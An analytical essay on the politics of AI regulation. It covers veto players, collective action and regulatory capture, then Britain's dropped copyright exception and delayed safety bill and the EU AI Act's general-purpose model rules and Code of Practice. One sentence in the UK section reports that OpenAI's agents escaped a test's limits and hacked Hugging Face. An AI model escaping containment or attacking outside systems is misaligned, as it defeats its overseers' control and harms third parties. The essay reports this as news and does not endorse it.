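# Which coalitions decide the fate of AI regulation, and what that means for safety rules

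## How AI rules get made and who organises around them

AI regulation consists of the laws that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence, and the detailed rules that agencies write under those laws. Some of these laws contain safety provisions, clauses meant to prevent severe harm. They may require companies to publish a safety plan, report incidents, open their practices to an outside auditor, or pay damages when a system hurts people. Legislators propose far more AI bills than they pass. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, put the number of AI-related bills in US state legislatures at more than 1,500 in one recent year.

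In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. In 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, a safety law that includes outside audits. The two bills differed both in their text and in the groups that organised around them. The main question for anyone who wants such rules is whether they pass only when the AI companies they bind are prepared to accept them.

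### Where a bill can die

A measure can fail before anyone votes on it if a government promises a bill and never introduces it, or leaves the drafting to a committee that the affected industry dominates. In 1997 the Peters Committee wrote a voluntary code of corporate governance for the Netherlands. A former chief executive chaired the committee. The stock exchange, pension funds and companies that issue securities had seats on it, but unions did not. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's book on business power, Dutch companies essentially ignored the code's forty recommendations. That suited the managers on the committee, who cared most about keeping their defences against hostile takeovers.

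Once a bill is introduced, it goes to a legislative committee, where a chair who dislikes it can often leave it off the agenda. Committees also weaken bills, because members want changes in return for their votes. An audit may become a self-assessment, or a threshold may rise until the rule covers only a few firms. The bill then goes to a floor vote, usually in two chambers that must agree on the same text. If it passes, a governor or president can sign or veto it, and the legislature needs an unusually large majority to override a veto.

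A law's effect can still change after it is signed. Many statutes leave the detail to an agency. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson's remark that some are so vague as to provide "little more than a general hunting license". The lobbying then moves to the agency, where fewer reporters follow it. Companies can also sue, and a judge can suspend a law, for example because it restricts speech. A later legislature can delay the start date, narrow the law or repeal it. In the US, Congress can also override state laws with a federal statute on the same matter, which is called preemption.

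Suppose a measure had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each of seven stages: drafting, committee, floor vote, signature, implementing rules, courts and later repeal. It would survive all seven about one time in five if those chances were independent, but they aren't, because legislators who expect a veto often trim a bill to avoid it. Even so, an opponent can lose at several stages and defeat the measure at a later one.

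A veto player is a person or body whose consent a measure needs. A bill can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the existing law (Tsebelis, *Veto Players*, 2002), so adding a veto player can shrink the set of bills that can pass but never enlarge it. Tsebelis argued in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) that change also gets harder when the players' views are far apart and when each player is internally united. A US federal law needs the House, the Senate and the president. An EU law needs the member states' ministers in the Council, the European Parliament and, usually, the European Commission. Tsebelis counted Britain as having a single veto player, the governing party. Whoever makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer, whom Tsebelis calls the "agenda setter", can choose the version it likes best among those the others will accept.

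There has often been no specific rule for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A company that wants to keep it that way needs only one veto player on its side, while supporters of a rule need all of them. Once the rule is in force, its supporters have the advantage, because repealing it also requires every veto player to agree.

### Who turns up

An organised interest is a company, association, union, campaign group or public office with the staff and money to press its case. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) lists four sources of its political power: the number of votes it can deliver, the public's sympathy for its message, its money, and whether its voters live where the electoral system makes their votes count. The groups in AI politics differ widely in how much of each they have.

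The regulated developers, the AI companies a rule would bind, have plenty of money. They generally want low compliance costs, little exposure to lawsuits, and one national rulebook instead of fifty state ones. Beyond that they often disagree. A firm that already publishes safety plans loses little when a law makes its rivals do the same. A firm that lets anyone download and alter its models has reason to fear a law that keeps it responsible for them after release. Investors in start-ups tend to want exemptions for small firms, or no rule. Trade associations represent many companies and can publicly oppose a bill while individual members stay silent about it.

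Deployers are organisations that use AI built by others, such as banks, hospitals and employers. They may hardly notice a rule on frontier models, but they fight rules on AI in hiring or lending because those rules apply to them directly. Music companies, publishers and other creative industries want developers to get consent and pay when they train models on their work. Unions want notice when software monitors workers, and they want a human to make the decision when software recommends firing someone.

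Child-safety groups want limits on what chatbots may do with minors, and few politicians want to oppose them publicly. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, want laws they can enforce and dislike federal bills that would override those laws. Safety organisations, the research and campaign groups that worry about catastrophes, ask for audits, incident reports and liability. They have expertise and some wealthy donors, but few voters behind them. Security agencies want to test powerful models and control who gets them. They are part of the government, so they seldom need to lobby publicly.

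Any of these groups form a coalition when they push for the same outcome on a measure, whether or not they coordinate or share a motive. A group may announce one position, lobby for another and settle for a third. Company press releases are a poor guide to what companies lobby for or accept.

### Why small groups beat large ones

People who share an interest do not necessarily act on it. In *Collective action* (2008), a summary of the theory he published in 1965, the economist Mancur Olson gave the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. A self-interested farmer won't pay dues to the organisation that lobbies for the tariff, because he gets the higher price whether or not he pays, and his dues alone are very unlikely to decide the vote. If an industry has only two large firms, each gets half of whatever its lobbying wins, which may be enough to cover the cost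 of the lobbying. That share shrinks as the group grows, to a tenth with ten firms and a millionth with a million people.

Large groups can overcome this problem if they reward members or punish those who stay out, as unions did with the closed shop, a workplace that hires only union members. Ostrom, who later studied cooperation in practice, noted that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". That name somewhat overstates his theory, which allows for such exceptions. Olson also saw that a member with an unusually large stake may pay for everybody. This fits AI safety campaigning fairly well, because a few rich donors can fund work that would benefit people who have never heard of them.

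OpenStax's *Special interest politics* illustrates the imbalance with a hypothetical clean-air rule that costs ten companies $8 million each and gives every American a benefit worth $10. The benefits total about $3.4 billion and the costs $80 million, yet the companies will lobby much harder, because hardly anyone will lobby for a $10 benefit.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that organised industries, as a rule, use this advantage to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They want the state to keep competitors out, which can be worth more to them than a subsidy they would have to share with newcomers. Stigler used the example of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. By the early 1930s every American state regulated their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks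 that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Comparing the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railway hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat.

This is thin evidence for a general theory of regulation. Stigler's other test, on why some occupations obtained licensing laws earlier than others, gave weaker results, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant. A critique on ProMarket, the publication of a Chicago research centre named after Stigler, called the findings "far from compelling" and added that events quickly overtook the theory. Within about a decade, Congress was dismantling the rules that protected airlines and trucking. Regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulators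 away from the public's interest and towards its own, is a real danger but not inevitable.

Industries also lobby more successfully when a group with moral motives supports the same rules. Yandle described this in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, written in 1983 when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. His example was laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, favour them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The two groups can support the same law without liking each other or even meeting.

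R Street applies this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, which can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. R Street also has its own position to defend, because it wants private standards and insurance to take the place of statutes. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses Olson and Stigler to reach a similar conclusion, that laws aimed at specific technologies tend to entrench established firms.

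### Where a frontier safety rule belongs

Wilson thought capture theory was much too simple. In *The Politics of Regulation*, the 1980 book that DeLong reviewed, he described four kinds of regulatory politics, depending on whether the costs and the benefits of a regulation each fall on a small, identifiable group or on the public at large. The examples below come from a teaching handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

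| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics: closing a tax loophole |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: rivers and harbours projects | Majoritarian politics: increases in welfare |

A frontier safety rule looks like entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of companies pay for the audits and carry the liability while everyone else gets a somewhat lower chance of disaster. The name refers to the political entrepreneur, the legislator or campaigner who has to rouse a public that would otherwise not get involved.

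AI safety is a hard version of the problem because nobody knows who the beneficiaries are, while developers know that they will have to fill in the forms. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter built on Wilson's table, gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who cannot organise because they do not yet know that they will be victims. The same is true of people who would die in an AI-assisted attack in 2030. If a rule prevents the attack, nobody will know to thank the legislator. DeLong also passed on a question from the legal scholar Peter Schuck about what happens when no one can tell how the costs and benefits will fall, which Wilson's table does not answer.

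Waiting for better evidence also carries a political risk. Callander described AI regulation as a race in which policymakers learn about harms mostly by watching the technology in use, while wider use makes the industry richer and better connected. By the time the right rule is clear, the industry may be able to block it.

Critics of AI regulation would classify the rule as client politics rather than entrepreneurial politics. If R Street and Dickinson are right, its benefits go to a few large developers, while its costs fall on consumers and on start-ups that never get going. The lobbying record can help settle this, because the biggest developers should be pushing for the bill under client politics and trying to block it under entrepreneurial politics.

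A rule can move out of the cell where it starts. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* recommends "judo politics", or redesigning a proposal so that different groups have a reason to organise. For instance, an audit requirement brings auditors paying customers, which gives them a reason to defend it. Entrepreneurial politics also sometimes succeeds without such help. Congress passed a car safety act in 1966, after road death rates had climbed. The big carmakers still had little presence in Washington then, whereas AI developers already have lobbyists there.

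### When voters pay attention

Much depends on salience, which is how much attention voters give an issue compared with other issues. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers of large firms got the rules they favoured in all four, often against substantial political opposition. Few voters cared about takeover law, so legislators and journalists deferred to the managers, who understood it. The managers' advantage faded when an issue became news. *Quiet politics* gives the example of conflicts of interest at accounting firms after the Enron scandal.

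Evidence from American lobbying supports this. American Affairs described a study by Mark A. Smith of well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest lobbying spenders, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Business groups can unite mainly on prominent issues, where politicians have to think about voters.

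Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, added that groups with less money can win if they draw press coverage to their issue, and that governments can exploit divisions among companies. Once it was clear that David Cameron's government would impose harsh structural reforms on Britain's large banks, each bank stopped defending their common interest and pursued its own. Governments may be able to exploit similar divisions among AI developers, which have different business models.

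People can worry about AI, however, without basing their vote on it. R Street cited a Pew poll in which 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25 per cent rated its benefits as high. A legislator can ignore that majority if its members will vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries. About 80 per cent of Americans in both parties favour stronger background checks at gun shows, according to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, but Congress has rejected them several times.

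### The claims to test

The strong claim is that AI companies have a veto in practice, though no constitution gives them one. On this claim, a safety provision passes only if the developers it regulates accept it, meaning that they support it or at least stop fighting it before the decisive vote or signature. If a provision becomes law while most of the developers it binds are still lobbying against it, the claim is false as a rule, though it might still hold as a tendency.

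The weak claim is that a provision needs some powerful organised interest behind it, which could equally be unions, publishers or attorneys general. This is more plausible but harder to test, because almost every bill has backers, and it is easy to call them powerful once the bill has passed. A fair test has to judge their strength before the outcome is known and include bills that failed.

A company's acceptance of a bill is hard to read as evidence of its influence. A company that drops its opposition after legislators gut a provision has shaped the result, but one that gives up because the bill is going to pass anyway has shaped very little. In R Street's own account, firms join in partly because they expect something worse. Dates help distinguish these cases, since a change of position is more likely to reflect influence if it follows an amendment than if it follows a lopsided vote.

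Coalitions may also matter less than either claim implies. If the personal beliefs and ambitions of governors and presidents decide the outcome, similar coalitions should get different results under different executives. If public attention decides it, a coalition that lost before a scandal should win after one, even with much the same members and money.

The type of rule is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from developers' consent. Publishing a safety plan costs a large developer little, while liability for a disaster could bankrupt it, so developers will tend to accept disclosure rules and resist liability. Legislators may have their own reasons to find disclosure rules easier to pass. In that case, developers' consent would be correlated with a rule's passage without causing it. The most useful cases for separating the two explanations are cheap rules that developers fought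 and expensive ones they accepted.

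## United Kingdom: a copyright exception dropped and a safety bill never introduced

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. Fifteen months later it dropped the plan. Before it won the July 2024 election, Labour had also promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to create them.

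### What an AI company may copy

British law requires permission to copy a copyrighted work unless an exception applies. Since 2014, one exception has allowed copying for text and data mining, which is computer analysis of works, but only for non-commercial research. The researcher must have lawful access to the work, for instance through a subscription, and must credit the source where practicable. Another exception covers temporary copies, such as those a web browser keeps, if they are an essential part of a technical process and have no economic value of their own. Some AI developers have cited both exceptions. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a developer who downloads works in Britain and meets neither set of conditions needs a licence.

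UK copyright law does not govern copying in other countries. The large AI firms that answered the government's consultation said they train their main models abroad, usually in the US, where they argue that training counts as "fair use". In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English court held that importing a model trained abroad could infringe copyright, but only if the model contained copies of protected works. It found no evidence that Stability's image generator did. Getty's appeal was still pending in March 2026. Meanwhile, the big developers could keep training abroad even if they lost the political argument in London.

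A Conservative government first tried to loosen copyright rules in June 2022, when it announced an exception allowing data mining for any purpose, including commercial ones, with no way for copyright owners to opt out. Music companies and publishers objected, a House of Lords committee backed them, and in February 2023 a minister told Parliament the plan would not go ahead. Officials then tried to get AI companies and copyright owners to agree on a voluntary code, but gave up in early 2024.

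Labour reopened the question on 17 December 2024 with a ten-week consultation on four options. Option 0 left the law unchanged. Option 1 strengthened copyright so that AI developers would need a licence in all cases. Option 2 was a broad exception without an opt-out, much like the 2022 plan. The government preferred option 3, an exception that let copyright owners opt out their work with a machine-readable signal, combined with more openness from developers about their training data. The EU already had a similar exception.

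### The campaign against the opt-out

Creators objected that the burden of opting out fell on them. A photographer can put an opt-out signal on her own website, but copies of her pictures may appear on hundreds of others. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents individual artists and writers, told the government that opting out large volumes of work would be "impossible". UK Music also rejected the principle of an opt-out, arguing that consent "must be obtained, never assumed".

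They also had money at stake. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39 per cent of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. Publishers feared that an exception would leave them "competing with free".

On the last day of the consultation, national newspapers ran the same protest on their front pages, and a large group of musicians, including Kate Bush, released a silent album of twelve tracks recorded in empty studios and performance spaces. The musicians used the track titles, read in order, to accuse the government of planning to "legalise music theft", according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025). The album's organiser, the composer Ed Newton-Rex, had resigned from Stability AI because he disagreed with the company's view of fair use. In *A year on from UK government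 consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the whole effort as "a well-coordinated campaign" that had succeeded.

The AI companies that option 3 was meant to attract did not much want it, so they gave ministers little help in defending the compromise. OpenAI and Anthropic argued for option 2. Google supported option 3 with changes, and techUK, the technology trade association, said some of its members saw it as the "minimum bar necessary" to compete with the EU. Several developers predicted that if opting out were easy, so many copyright owners would do so that the exception would be nearly useless.

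### What the House of Lords asked for

Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords without a party, proposed copyright amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mostly with other matters such as digital identity checks. Peers passed them in January 2025. The amendments would have required AI companies with a link to Britain to obey British copyright law wherever they trained their models, and to disclose which works they had collected. The government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove them.

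Kidron returned in May with a narrower disclosure requirement, which peers passed by 272 votes to 125. The Commons removed it again, and the bill went back and forth between the chambers for a month, a process that Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* called "protracted Parliamentary ping-pong". The Lords gave way in June, as they nearly always do by convention when the elected chamber insists.

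In return, the government agreed that the Act would require ministers to publish three documents: an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI, both before 18 March 2026, and a progress statement in the meantime. The report had to make proposals on disclosure, licensing and enforcement, and consider models trained abroad. But the Act put no new duty on any AI company and didn't rule out the opt-out exception.

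This concession was small but had some value, because the deadline forced ministers to revisit an unpopular proposal publicly, under Parliament's scrutiny, within nine months.

### Counting the responses

The government received 11,520 responses to its consultation, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email. The first results, published in the *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) by the science and culture departments (DSIT and DCMS), cover only the online responses. For the March 2026 report, officials also read the emails and recorded a preference where they could find one.

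| Option | Online replies only | Online replies and emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0: leave the law alone | 7% | 10% |
| 1: require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2: broad exception, no opt-out | 0.5% | lowest support, no figure given |
| 3: exception with opt-out (preferred by the government) | 3% | 3% |

If the 81 per cent is a share of all 11,520 responses, only around 400 of the emails backed mandatory licensing, and about as many wanted no change. The difference matters less because many supporters of option 1 were content with existing copyright law and mainly wanted help enforcing it, above all by making developers disclose what they had used. On either reading of the figure, more than nine in ten respondents chose an option with no new exception.

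These figures don't measure public opinion, because the respondents were volunteers rather than a representative sample, and people who expect to lose money are the most likely to volunteer. More than 3,000 responses followed templates from campaigners, and officials counted each one separately. About 80 officials read the responses, after the government promised not to use AI for the job. Most voters may well agree with the musicians, but we can't tell from these figures. They do show how many people each side could persuade to respond, which is useful to a minister who expects opposition.

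### The decision of March 2026

The government announced that a copyright exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but put nothing in its place. Birketts' *Copyright and artificial intelligence UK government report March 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, noted that none of the four options would proceed for the time being. The government cited the strong views in the consultation, the gaps in its evidence, and how fast the technology and foreign law were changing. It said it would reform copyright only when confident that a change would serve both creators and the wider economy.

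Creators got no new rights. The government offered to develop "best practice" on disclosure with industry and to watch how other countries' rules worked. It declined to intervene in the licensing market. It also declined to extend copyright law to models trained abroad, partly because some developers might respond by withdrawing their products from Britain. Rights holders kept the existing law, which they had successfully defended but still found hard to enforce.

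The creators' victory is also not secure. The government did not rule out a narrower exception, perhaps for scientific research, and Osborne Clarke, another law firm, read the report as ruling nothing out. Ministers also promised to explore protection for performers against AI copies of their voices and faces. That could eventually give creators a new right, but as of March the government had only planned a consultation for summer 2026.

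### The bill that never arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. In that July's King's Speech, which sets out the legislative programme, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but it listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

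In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the safety bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now planned a single large bill covering both safety and copyright. This tied a fairly narrow safety measure to the bitter dispute over copyright. By September 2026 the government still had not introduced a bill (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*).

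In the meantime Britain has relied on the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests advanced models. The institute has good access to the leading companies, but only because they agree to give it. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the same letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), she questioned Matt Clifford's new lobbying job at Anthropic. Clifford had been an AI adviser to the prime minister and still chaired a public research agency. The appointment gave Anthropic a well-connected advocate, but it doesn't show that the company lobbied against a British bill.

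On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for legislation to create a single regulator with power to punish companies, set stricter duties for riskier systems, and ban some uses outright (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). In a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee nine days later, the AI minister did not commit to a bill but said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

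On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The government has no legal power to examine a model before release or to stop one. Companies have no general duty to report incidents, and nobody independent has to check their safety claims. The committee wanted targeted laws to close these gaps and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

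Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, answered questions from senior MPs on 30 November and read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wanted countries to agree on human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Britain would pursue this "Manchester Compact" as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

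Two of those principles, incident reporting and independent checks, match gaps that the business committee wanted Parliament to fill. Burnham disagreed with the committee mainly about whether legislation or international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that, when asked about an AI bill, he indicated that the principles should come first. The target for the compact is a summit in November 2027. Burnham accepted that some safeguards might have to start sooner. He said a cyber security bill could carry extra requirements, but admitted that it did not cover the wider problem. The government has given no timetable for its own AI bill.

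### Why the results differed

The creative industries were better organised than the supporters of a safety law, and they were defending something they already owned. Their members could roughly estimate their financial losses, and the newspapers among them could campaign on their own front pages. On Wilson's table, the copyright dispute, unlike the safety bill, was a fight between two concentrated interests. Safety campaigners did find allies in Parliament, including Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who opened a Lords debate on controlling advanced AI in January 2026 and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for helping with his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But a minister can answer such a debate in a few minutes without taking any further action.

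Organisation explains only part of the result, because the creative industries lost when they asked for something new. In 2025 they sought a disclosure duty with the same celebrities, newspapers and peers behind them, and the government refused. It refused again in March 2026, after receiving thousands of responses in favour of stronger copyright. The AI companies also failed to get the broad exception they wanted. Since 2022 British ministers have considered two kinds of copyright exception, a disclosure duty, tougher rules for imported models and a law on frontier safety, and none of these has passed, regardless of which industry wanted it.

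That is odd for a country that Tsebelis counted as having a single veto player. Labour won a large majority in 2024 and could have passed any of these measures. It could also drop them without a vote, so the decisive arguments took place inside the government. Opponents needed ministers to hesitate, while supporters needed them to choose a text, find parliamentary time and defend every clause.

People also agree more easily on opposing a proposal than on what a new law should say. A novelist who wanted compulsory licences and a record label that liked the existing law could both oppose option 3, but people who want an AI bill may want quite different bills. The human rights committee was concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress across the whole economy, while the business committee concentrated on access to frontier models and the power to halt them. A minister who picks one version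 disappoints some supporters of the other, while combining them gives more industries a reason to object.

American pressure may have mattered, but the evidence is limited. The Guardian's sources described ministers who wanted to align with Washington, not threats from Washington. Britain refused the copyright exception that leading American developers wanted, so it doesn't simply do what they ask. But the refusal did them little harm, because they could keep training in the US. A safety law that applied to every powerful model offered in Britain would be harder to avoid, and the American government might react more strongly to it.

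The delay to the safety bill fits the government's economic policy fairly well. Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025*, said Britain "must think like the US" on AI. His successor, Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, said the government was determined "to win for Britain on AI". A government with that aim has a reason to put off new duties on AI companies. The same aim should have favoured the copyright exception, but ministers also wanted the creative industries to grow. They also doubted that an exception would attract much investment, since where companies train models also depends on energy prices and the supply of computing power.

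No industry of comparable size makes the economic case for a safety law. The business committee tried to make that case, arguing that people will not adopt AI they distrust and that Britain could sell AI testing services abroad. For now, testing firms are a much weaker ally for supporters of a safety law than the music business was for defenders of copyright.

The British case provides little evidence about whether AI companies hold a veto over safety rules, because ministers never published a draft for them to accept or fight. In the transcript posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister said some people in the AI labs had told him that "intervention is needed". He was recounting a private conversation about principles while making the case for those principles. A company can sincerely want global guardrails and still oppose a British law that lets an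 official stop its next release.

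## European Union: rules for general-purpose models kept, high-risk rules delayed

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a full AI statute, the AI Act, which it passed in 2024. The Act's rules on AI in hiring, lending and similar uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 27 July a new law postponed them until December 2027. The rules on the most powerful models kept their original dates, although those rules bind some of the world's richest companies.

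### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly every EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states, each propose changes. Negotiators from the three bodies then settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues.

In the Council, a law normally needs the votes of 15 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35 per cent can therefore block it. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47 per cent, so they need only one more state, of any size, to form a veto player in Tsebelis's sense.

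The Commission's first draft of the AI Act in 2021 covered only applications of AI. Policymakers added the underlying models after ChatGPT launched in 2022 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The Act therefore has two main sets of duties, which apply to largely different companies.

One set of rules covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used where errors can seriously harm people. Some stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check the training data, keep logs and design the systems so that humans can oversee them. Organisations that deploy them have lighter duties. Colorado passed a similar law in 2024.

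The other set covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 computing operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

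The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", or the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also apply the label to a model below the threshold.

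A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By this estimate, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

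### Late 2023: three governments oppose binding rules

In June 2023 Parliament voted for duties on every developer of a foundation model, then the usual name for a general-purpose model. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy, whatever the model's size. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, described how the big American companies had tried to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. They wanted the duties to fall on the companies that build products with their models. The report was based on lobbying documents and about a dozen interviews.

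The most serious threat to Parliament's plan came from European governments. At a technical meeting of the Council on 9 November 2023, opponents objected to any rules on foundation models. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

Later that month, in a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" as their alternative. They argued that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such" (Rinke, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*). Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes would at first have carried no penalties.

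The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha backed this position. Taylor Wessing wrote that both feared excessive regulation and that the French and German governments had made a "sudden U-turn" under pressure from national AI companies. Mistral was well connected, since its advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. But both governments also wanted a European competitor to OpenAI and might have protected these firms without much persuasion.

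Parliament's negotiators refused to accept voluntary codes. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to warn against dropping foundation models from the Act, and Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, called the proposal "regulation-washing". Smaller European companies also stood to lose, because if a model's developer had no duties, a firm that built a medical product on the model would be responsible for a system it could not inspect.

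The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Parliament got binding duties with fines but gave up its plan to make every developer manage broad risks. Developers of models below the threshold now mainly have to document them and respect copyright, and those that release a model openly are exempt from most of the documentation duties. The three governments gave up their proposal for self-regulation without penalties. Part of that proposal survived in the codes of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the law.

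The threshold also helped the European start-ups, because no model that Mistral had released by then took anywhere near 10^25 operations to train. The heaviest duties therefore fell mainly on American companies, which had far more money for lobbying but no government to represent them in the Council.

The largest developers had asked to be left out of the Act, but the EU included them, which counts against the strong claim that safety provisions pass only with the developers' consent. The counterexample is imperfect, because start-ups objected most loudly in the final weeks and the compromise gave them much of what they needed. It is less clear whether the American firms still opposed the final version.

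### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it gives little detail on which risks or how. The Commission left those details to a Code of Practice. A company that signs the code can rely on it to show compliance, while one that refuses has to satisfy the Commission some other way. Developers therefore had good reason to lobby as hard over the code as they had over the Act.

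In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment. The experts published drafts in November, December and March. They missed a May deadline and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began.

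The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used interviews with insiders and lobbying papers to investigate how the code was drafted. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published in April 2025, they reported that model developers had attended separate workshops with the experts, while most other participants had only large online meetings and written comments. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* listed Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies with this access. According to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), the two groups concluded that tech companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the code. The Commission denied diluting it.

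The same groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, alleging that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The European Writers' Council also called the procedures "flawed" in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), though it wanted stronger copyright rules from the code and so had its own reasons to criticise the process.

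The drafts differed most on which risks developers had to look for. The first listed six:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the third draft, in March 2025, the main list of risks no longer included automated research, and discrimination had been moved to a second list of risks that developers only had to consider. Members of Parliament protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quoted their complaint that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what legislators had agreed.

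The final code still required developers to assess the four remaining risks. It also required them to search for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, so the legislators got part of what they wanted. Developers had to have independent outside evaluators test the riskiest models, unless a model was about as safe as one already assessed or the developer could not find anyone qualified.

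People disagree about whether the code was weakened, partly because they worry about different risks. Between the first draft and the last, the code's provisions on discrimination became weaker, but nearly everything on engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control stayed in. Provisions on these last two risks are closer to what this comparison calls safety provisions.

### Access and influence

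Invitation lists and meeting records can prove that companies had access, meaning that they could put their case to the people writing a rule. To prove that they had influence, meaning that their case changed the rule, an investigator would have to know what the drafters would have written without hearing it.

To judge whether a company influenced the drafters, one can check whether it asked for a change before they made it, whether others wanted the change too, and which of the company's requests failed. For the code, the campaign groups have good evidence of unequal access. They also have some evidence of influence, because the drafts moved in a direction that companies had pushed for. But the experts may have had their own reasons for the changes. Discrimination depends heavily on how somebody uses a model, for instance to screen job applicants, and the Act's high-risk rules already cover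 many of those uses.

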